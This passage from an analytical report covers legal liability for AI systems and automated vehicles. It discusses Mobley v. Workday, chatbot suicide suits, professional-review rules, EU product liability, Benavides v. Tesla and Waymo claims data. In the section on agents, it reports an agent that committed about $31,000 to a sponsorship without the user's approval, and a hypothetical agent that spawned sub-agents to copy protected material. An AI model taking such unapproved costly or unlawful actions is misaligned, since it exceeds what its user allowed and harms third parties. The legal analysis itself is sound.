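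Signs that no human was involved helped Mobley. One rejection email arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and Lin thought it plausible to infer from such emails that the decision was automated. Mobley would have had weaker evidence against a vendor whose customers had a recruiter confirm each rejection during office hours, even if the recruiter barely read the applications.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination part of the case against Workday to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday now relies heavily on the role of recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters and hiring managers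 at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

If Workday wins, each of those people would have to sue alone, and most would probably give up because a lawyer would cost more than they could expect to recover. The recruiters' involvement would then have reduced Workday's legal risk by making the claims hard to combine, even if the recruiters had always followed the software's ranking.

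Lin ruled against Workday again in June 2026, finding that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to the company's screening of people outside the state because the alleged conduct took place at its Californian headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability to proceed. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. Lin's rulings determine which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has ordered Workday to pay damages.

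### Whether a chatbot is a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether strict product liability applies to software. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with the service's chatbots. Character Technologies argued that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside product liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

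In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida rejected that argument, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in a conversation. Garcia could therefore pursue her complaints that the service did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and lacked a way to report problems. The court also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

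Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before it reached a jury, along with several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and that the companies disclosed no terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The ruling on products remains, but other courts don't have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, but also raised the possibility that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

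Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three of the private complaints, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested the allegations in the October complaints.

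One lawsuit bears directly on who is liable when AI replaces a licensed professional. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they argue that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming a doctor, because no doctor approved the schedule.

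### Deployments that never reach a court

These cases show that deployers and developers face some liability risk, and which legal theories can survive a first challenge. They are much less informative about how much defendants might owe. Moffatt won C$812, Garcia's settlement is secret, and *Mobley* has not reached damages. People also have to know they have a claim before they can sue. Claims Journal reports that few applicants have sued over AI screening, and experts suggest one reason is that many don't know an employer used it.

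Court records are even weaker evidence of deterrence, because no one can sue a company over automation it decided not to use. According to Workday's filings, 112 of the employers the plaintiffs applied to had turned on one of the disputed AI features, and nearly 500 had not. The filings don't show how many of the 500 feared a lawsuit, since some may have disliked the price or never considered the feature.

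The outcome in *Moffatt* is ambiguous in the same way. The technology site Ars Technica found no chatbot on Air Canada's website a few days after the decision, but the airline did not explain why.

Liability has not stopped firms from using AI in hiring. Three years after Mobley sued, Claims Journal reports that numerous surveys find more than 80% of American employers use such tools. Without *Mobley*, the share might have been higher, or employers might have let the software reject more people without a recruiter's involvement. Testing that would require comparing similar firms that faced different liability rules.

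### When a professional stands between the developer and the victim

Drug law has the most developed example of a rule that limits a manufacturer's liability when a human stands between the product and its user. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor usually has no separate duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. *Acting with AI* notes that courts have sometimes applied the doctrine even when the manufacturer also marketed to patients, and cites a 2012 Texas Supreme Court decision.

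The paper applies the same reasoning to AI tools for doctors and lawyers. A developer that adequately informs these professionals about uncertainty, sources and the tool's limits can leave verification to them. The doctrine should not protect a developer that presents false information as reliable and withholds what they would need to judge it.

This arrangement is unusually favorable to a developer, which pays for a smaller share of the harm while a hospital or law firm pays for the reviewer. The hospital gets no similar reduction because it remains liable for its doctor's negligence. The doctrine concerns warnings, so a developer may still face a claim that its design was defective.

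A professional who signs without checking can be punished for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The risk of such a penalty gives professionals some incentive to review work substantively, at least where errors are as easy to expose as a case that doesn't exist.

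The proposed RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers federal immunity from civil suits over their products' errors when a licensed professional used the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation, including the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

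Supporters of the bill argue that professionals already have training, malpractice insurance and a duty to their clients, and that better documentation would help them do their job. This is reasonable for errors that depend on the client, such as a drug dose that is wrong for one patient's kidneys, but weaker for faults in the model itself, which the developer can usually prevent at the lowest cost. The immunity also doesn't depend on how carefully the professional checks the output, so it would protect a developer just as much when the review is cursory.

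Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed nearly the opposite in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product claims against developers in federal court, including claims for defective design and inadequate warnings. Deployers would take on a developer's liability if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. A professional's sign-off would not automatically make the developer immune. Both bills remain proposals and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

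Congress could also override state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself abolish state tort law, and the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 still brought their cases under state law.

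### Europe's product rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a human's presence does less to protect developers from liability. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it was not careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Systems put on the market before then remain under the 1985 rules, whose application to software was disputed.

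If a European insurer's defective software fetches the wrong scan, a nurse fails to notice, and the patient loses the use of a leg, the nurse's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the nurse's employer afterwards, but it can't require the patient to collect that part from someone else. An American jury can often divide fault between a company and the person using its system, as one did between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

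The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. A company remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

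The directive lets individuals, but not businesses, claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. Financial loss and discrimination don't count as damage on their own, so a person who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system cannot claim under it.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, a victim who sues a private company generally has to rely on the older national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive where they can.

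The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of the remaining cases. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to meet. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Victims could also have asked courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims over a biased loan decision therefore depend on each country's fault rules and on discrimination and data protection law. Data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machines, which gives deployers a separate reason to involve a person.

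### What the contract leaves with the deployer

Courts decide what a victim can collect, but a contract between developer and deployer can shift the final cost from one to the other. The developer typically disclaims any promise that its system's output is accurate and caps what it owes the deployer, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. Some developers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims against the deployer, but the indemnities that AI companies advertise mainly cover copyright claims.

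Suppose a health insurer pays $200,000 a year for software that drafts its coverage refusals, and a fault in the software leads to $7 million in successful claims against the insurer, none of them about copyright. If the contract has a standard cap of one year's fees, the insurer recovers at most $200,000 from the developer and bears the other 97%. The developer, who could have fixed the fault most cheaply, loses only that amount and perhaps a customer. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap.

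The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. *Mobley* matters to vendors because a job applicant who can sue the vendor directly also avoids the cap, although a contract clause may require the employer to reimburse the vendor. The AI LEAD Act would restrict developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and the European directive bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

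Vendors also use contracts to call for human review. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI tells users to evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also cap the company's liability at $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review content or decisions before the customer finalises them in consumer-facing uses in fields such as healthcare, law and insurance.

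Such terms may prevent harm, and they also give the vendor an argument if harm occurs. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the teenager had broken its terms, including a rule that minors need a parent's consent. A deployer that skips a required review could face a similar argument. But unless the contract specifies what the reviewer must do, the deployer can meet the requirement with a quick signature, and the vendor has little reason to check.

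### Whether AI agents need new rules

One view is that ordinary tort law is enough. Rivers needed only the usual test for misleading information, and Lin used a definition of "employer" that Congress wrote decades before modern AI. With general rules, nobody has to predict the technology. *Acting with AI* largely takes this view, arguing that courts already know how to divide responsibility when people plan and act together, and should apply those methods to AI agents.

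The paper sorts each harmful step by how it relates to what the user wanted. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Heyneman chose the goal but not the method, much like a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The paper argues that responsibility should therefore shift towards the company that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. It compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business, and argues that the developer should be strictly liable in that case.

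When a professional follows an agent's advice, the paper's proposed test is whether the professional had enough information to question that advice. The paper treats the agent's log of instructions, actions and approvals as the main evidence in each type of case.

The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would make some human involvement part of reasonable care. The agent would have to describe any action that is irreversible, costly, legally significant or harmful to third parties, and get approval before taking it. It would also have to show its uncertainty, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. If the company's logs were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the company's case. A user who knowingly switched off the approval steps might share the blame.

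These logs would partly solve the problem Shavell identified, that courts can only require care they can observe. A log can show that a person saw the planned payment and approved it 40 seconds later, but not that the person thought about it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are less confident in existing doctrine. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user made a lawful, general request and did not know about the copying. Copyright law can hold a supervisor liable for someone else's infringement, but only if the supervisor had the right and ability to control it. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

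This example reverses the usual argument about liability and human oversight, because if liability depends on knowledge and control, a firm that watches its agents closely may be easier to sue than one that leaves them alone. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since releasing an agent without supervision can itself be careless. But the victim must still show that the harm was foreseeable, and AB 316 still allows the firm to argue that it was not.

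Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. Courts would treat the system's goals as evidence of intent, what it could predict as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence on the standard of care. A diagram of who influenced whom would help courts divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

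The two papers start from different positions, but both keep liability with people and companies and rely on technical evidence about the agent. Existing law looks adequate when a company uses AI to deal with its own customers or applicants, as in *Moffatt* and *Mobley*. The case for new evidence rules is stronger when an agent takes many steps that nobody specifically requested. Both papers apply their proposals to real cases, including *Mata* and a scenario based on *Garcia* in *Acting with AI*. These examples show how a court might divide the blame, but the effect of either proposal on what firms pay depends on whether courts adopt it.

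## Autonomous vehicles: crash cases, liability rules and insurance claims

Cars are the longest-running example of a machine taking over a task while a person supervises it. Engineers sort automated driving systems into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within the area and conditions its maker has specified. Car crashes are hard to hide, and insurers have priced human driving for about a century. Cars therefore provide a count of how often people and machines cause claims, which lawsuits over chatbots and hiring software don't.

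### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not respond for another second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.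 Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was in control.

Vasquez had the authority and the means to stop the car, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, supervising its test drivers poorly, and failing to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had put two employees in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed one. Managers could review recordings of the remaining driver but rarely did.

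A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and gave little explanation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. One likely reason she was charged and Uber was not is that phone records and a video from inside the car were enough to make a case against her. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to prove criminal fault in engineering and staffing decisions made by many people over months.

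Vasquez closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but her conviction did not save Uber money. Because she was an employee, Uber faced civil claims for her negligence as well as its own, and it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, in Pittsburgh, it again put two people in each car. Fear of another claim, the publicity and Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests may all have contributed to that decision.

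### Benavides v. Tesla

A carmaker whose customers supervise the driving is in a better legal position than Uber was, because it is not liable for their negligence. *Benavides v. Tesla* tested how much this protects the carmaker. The facts below come from the 2025 *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial.

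On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph. While he did so, the car kept steering, but a message on the screen warned him that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

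McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. He knew he had to watch the road even with Autopilot on, though he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Neither side disputed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. McGee looks like the cheapest cost avoider if only those five seconds are considered.

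Tesla looks much worse in light of the three months before the crash, when McGee received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns. Tesla could have made that change in software for every car at once, which is probably easier than getting every driver to stay alert. However, Moore conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot.

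The owner's manual said drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on anyway. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and the plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already did so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later found that Autopilot had weak checks on the driver yet controlled the car enough to encourage drivers to trust it.

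Tesla's publicity had also played down the need for a driver to supervise the car. Tesla said in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and compared a human driver to an elevator operator. These statements are weaker evidence about McGee himself, because nothing shows that he saw the commercial and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. But the statements made it harder for Tesla to present the driver as an essential safeguard.

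Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of Benavides Leon's death and Angulo's injuries. Bloom rejected this because an injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. She let two strict product liability claims go to trial, for defective design and inadequate warnings. She dismissed the claim that Tesla had carelessly misled people, since neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

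On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that total was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. It could award them only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

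It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal, although a California state jury had cleared Tesla in another fatal case in 2023. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, Electrek (2026) reports. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

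### The appeal and the value of a driver

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 several business groups, including the main trade association for American home, car and business insurers, filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the jury penalised Tesla for lacking features that were not standard at the time: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The last of these might have caused other crashes by making cars brake for no reason. The groups also argue that a maker has no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as driving without looking.

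The plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needs these features, but not that every car does. According to the brief, Tesla could therefore have reduced its exposure by selling a car with no driver assistance, which might have been less safe. The groups call this incentive an "innovation tax". Fortune (2025) reports that other carmakers worried about paying for accidents that reckless drivers cause.

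The concern is reasonable because a liability rule that penalises partial automation can discourage useful features. But the plaintiffs' evidence suggested that Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads instead of removing it, as General Motors did with a similar system. Their broader answer is that Tesla had to guard against McGee's carelessness because it was foreseeable and Tesla made it more likely. This argument seems stronger for the road restriction and the repeated strikeouts than for the emergency braking, since the plaintiffs' experts never established that the brakes should have worked in that situation.

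The dispute over punitive damages is about whether Tesla should pay any and, if so, how much. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over a similar crash, finding that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had warned drivers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, adds that Tesla had tried to reduce misuse and that the jury mainly blamed someone else. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had distinguished *Banner* because the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

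Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla's supporters apply the cap to Tesla's $42.6 million share, which gives a limit of $127.7 million. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, so the award fell well below the limit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn or reduce the award. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

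McGee, the driver, took two-thirds of the fault, which reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by $86 million. Without a driver to blame, Tesla might have owed the full $129 million. Hanson Bridgett makes the same point about driverless trucks, which have no human driver to share the fault. But Tesla's failure to make sure its drivers were supervising also led to the punitive damages. The table compares what Tesla would pay under the possible outcomes, excluding interest and legal fees.

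| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200.0m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Hypothetical: no driver to blame, no punitive damages | $129.0m | $0 | $129.0m |

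If the verdict stands, or if the court only applies the cap to Tesla's share, Tesla will owe more with an inattentive driver than it would have owed with no driver. If the court removes the punitive damages, Tesla will owe a third of what it would have owed with no driver. The appeal therefore matters a great deal to any maker that relies on a driver it knows is not paying attention. The comparison is limited because a jury could also award punitive damages over a driverless car, and such a car might not have made the same mistake.

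A camera in a car can record where a driver is looking, which partly solves Shavell's problem that courts cannot observe some kinds of care. Courts can therefore demand better supervision from drivers than from most people who review an AI system's work. The same records can also hurt the maker. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for wilful violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

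The verdict has not made Tesla consistently stricter with drivers. In December 2025, four months after the verdict, Musk said that Tesla's latest software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most states ban texting while driving. Hanson Bridgett notes that even the full $243 million is small for a company worth about $1 trillion. Tesla also settled a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and cleared the case for a jury. The settlement is confidential, so other makers can't learn what the claim cost.

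Other developments favour Tesla. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. The driver's conduct also remains important evidence. In July 2026, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that a Tesla driver had fully pressed the accelerator before hitting a house in Texas and killing a woman inside.

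### Rules that put responsibility on the company

Britain decides in advance who is responsible instead of leaving it to a jury. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver without a person monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

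The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving or speeding while the system is driving. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, she must do so, and her immunity ends a set period after the signal. The car has to give her enough time to respond, and she has no legal duty to watch for failures it has not detected.

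If the company breaks the rules, regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself, which would directly address the kind of advertising in *Benavides*.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to prove a software defect. The insurer is better able than the victim to sue a car company, and if insurers regularly recover their losses, makers will bear the cost of their own errors. The government plans to bring the full 2024 regime into force in the second half of 2027, so that regime has no claims record yet.

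Under the British system, makers that want customers to stop watching the road must seek authorisation and accept responsibility. Otherwise, the customer remains the driver. McGee's car was Level 2, so he would have remained the driver and the immunity would not have helped him.

Some carmakers have voluntarily accepted responsibility. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were driving themselves. Mercedes-Benz made a narrower commitment, but for a system it sold to customers. Its Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. Mercedes said it would take responsibility while the system was driving correctly within its limits. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only below 40 mph, on certain highways and in good conditions.

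Mercedes paused Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* attributed the decision to weak demand and high production costs. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 system that works in more places but requires the driver to supervise. Liability was not among the reported reasons, but it also favors Level 2. A Level 3 system needs extra hardware and leaves the maker responsible, while a Level 2 system costs less to build and has a supervising driver who can take much of the blame. Unless customers will pay a lot to look away from the road, makers have good reasons to sell Level 2 systems.

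### What the claims data show

The best insurance evidence on driverless cars comes from a 2024 study by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo. It covers 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted third-party liability claims, in which somebody outside the policy seeks money for injury or property damage. These claims are more relevant to insurance prices than crash counts are, because the owner of a stationary car hit from behind usually faces no liability claim.

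One study compared Waymo with a baseline of privately insured human drivers, drawn from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. It adjusted the baseline to match the areas where Waymo operated. A second baseline included only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
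|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. If claims are independent random events, a count of two injury claims is compatible with a true average of up to about seven. Even at seven, Waymo would have 72% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The equivalent lower bound for the reduction in property damage claims is about 78%.

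The study has several weaknesses. Waymo employees helped write it, and Swiss Re has a business interest in insuring autonomous cars. The cities were mostly warm, and Waymo was not yet offering the public rides on freeways, whereas the human baseline included all kinds of driving. Insurers record where a car's owner lives more reliably than where the car goes, so the adjustment for location is imperfect. Some claims arrive years after a crash, and both injury claims were still open when the study appeared. The baseline consists of private motorists, who may drive better or worse than the taxi drivers that Waymo replaces.

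The study counts claims but not their cost. One catastrophic injury could cost more than dozens of dented doors, and 25.3 million miles is too few to conclude much about deaths, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. A larger study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles and counts crashes instead of insurance claims. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a human benchmark, results consistent with those of the claims study.

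### A discount for letting the software drive

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its per-mile rate when a Tesla is driving with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 software. The discount started in Arizona, and Lemonade uses data from the car to tell when the software is on. If an owner uses the software for 70% of her miles, the part of her premium that depends on mileage falls by about 35%.

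Lemonade said the discount reflected data showing much lower risk when the software was driving. It had little claims experience of its own with such a policy then, so the price was largely a forecast. Software and human miles are also difficult to compare, because owners may use the software on easier roads and take over when it struggles, which would make the software's miles look safer and the human miles more dangerous. An insurer can correct for road type and weather, but it is harder to correct for drivers taking over because they sense trouble.

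A person is supposed to be supervising during every discounted mile, and some of the safety benefit may come from that supervision, so the discount does not show that removing the driver would be safe. The discount also rewards owners for using the software more, which could make them less attentive. If inattentive owners cause more claims, Lemonade will have a reason to charge them more, provided it can observe their attention as well as their mileage.

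### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began some rides with no employee in the car. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in their first eight months, according to a headline listed with Stempel's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*. That figure can't be compared with the records of Waymo or human drivers without the number of miles driven and the severity of each crash, and an employee was present for most of that period.

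In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because a fault affecting its whole fleet meant they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children off. Shared faults like this make losses correlated and therefore expensive to insure, although Waymo could also correct every car at once.

When a car has no driver, the company becomes the obvious defendant, even if a person contributed to the accident. A cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo in 2025, alleging that a passenger had opened a car door into her path and that Waymo's warning system had failed. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

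California requires companies that deploy autonomous cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, using insurance, a bond or their own money. An insurer's refusal to cover a company as rich as Alphabet or Tesla would not necessarily keep its cars off the road, because the company could pay for accidents itself. A start-up would find it harder to operate without an insurer. The requirement is low compared with the $129 million of losses in *Benavides*.

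A single crash can end a driverless service, as happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

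Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid about $2.1 million in federal and state penalties over its reporting. Even the higher settlement estimate is about 0.1% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Losing permission to operate and the trust of regulators harmed Cruise far more than the injury claim did, so tort liability was at most a small part of why the business ended.

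Driverless taxis still have remote human support. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They respond to queries from the car's software, such as whether a lane is blocked, but the software continues to drive. They therefore cannot catch most sudden errors, and help mainly when the software detects that it is uncertain and there is time to wait for an answer.

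Remote staff can also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a query asking whether the bus's signals were on. A remote worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. A staff of seventy that may be enough on an ordinary day may also be far too small when the whole fleet needs help. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once that the replies were slow and cars blocked junctions.

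The insurance claims in the Swiss Re and Waymo study therefore reflect software with remote support, and an insurer that set prices from them would be pricing both. If Waymo cut its remote staff, past claims would predict future claims less reliably.

### How insurance prices affect the driver

If a driverless car causes fewer and cheaper claims than a human driver, a premium that accurately reflects risk falls when the company removes the driver. Liability then encourages automation. The size of this effect can be estimated from the Swiss Re and Waymo figures, with some assumptions about costs.

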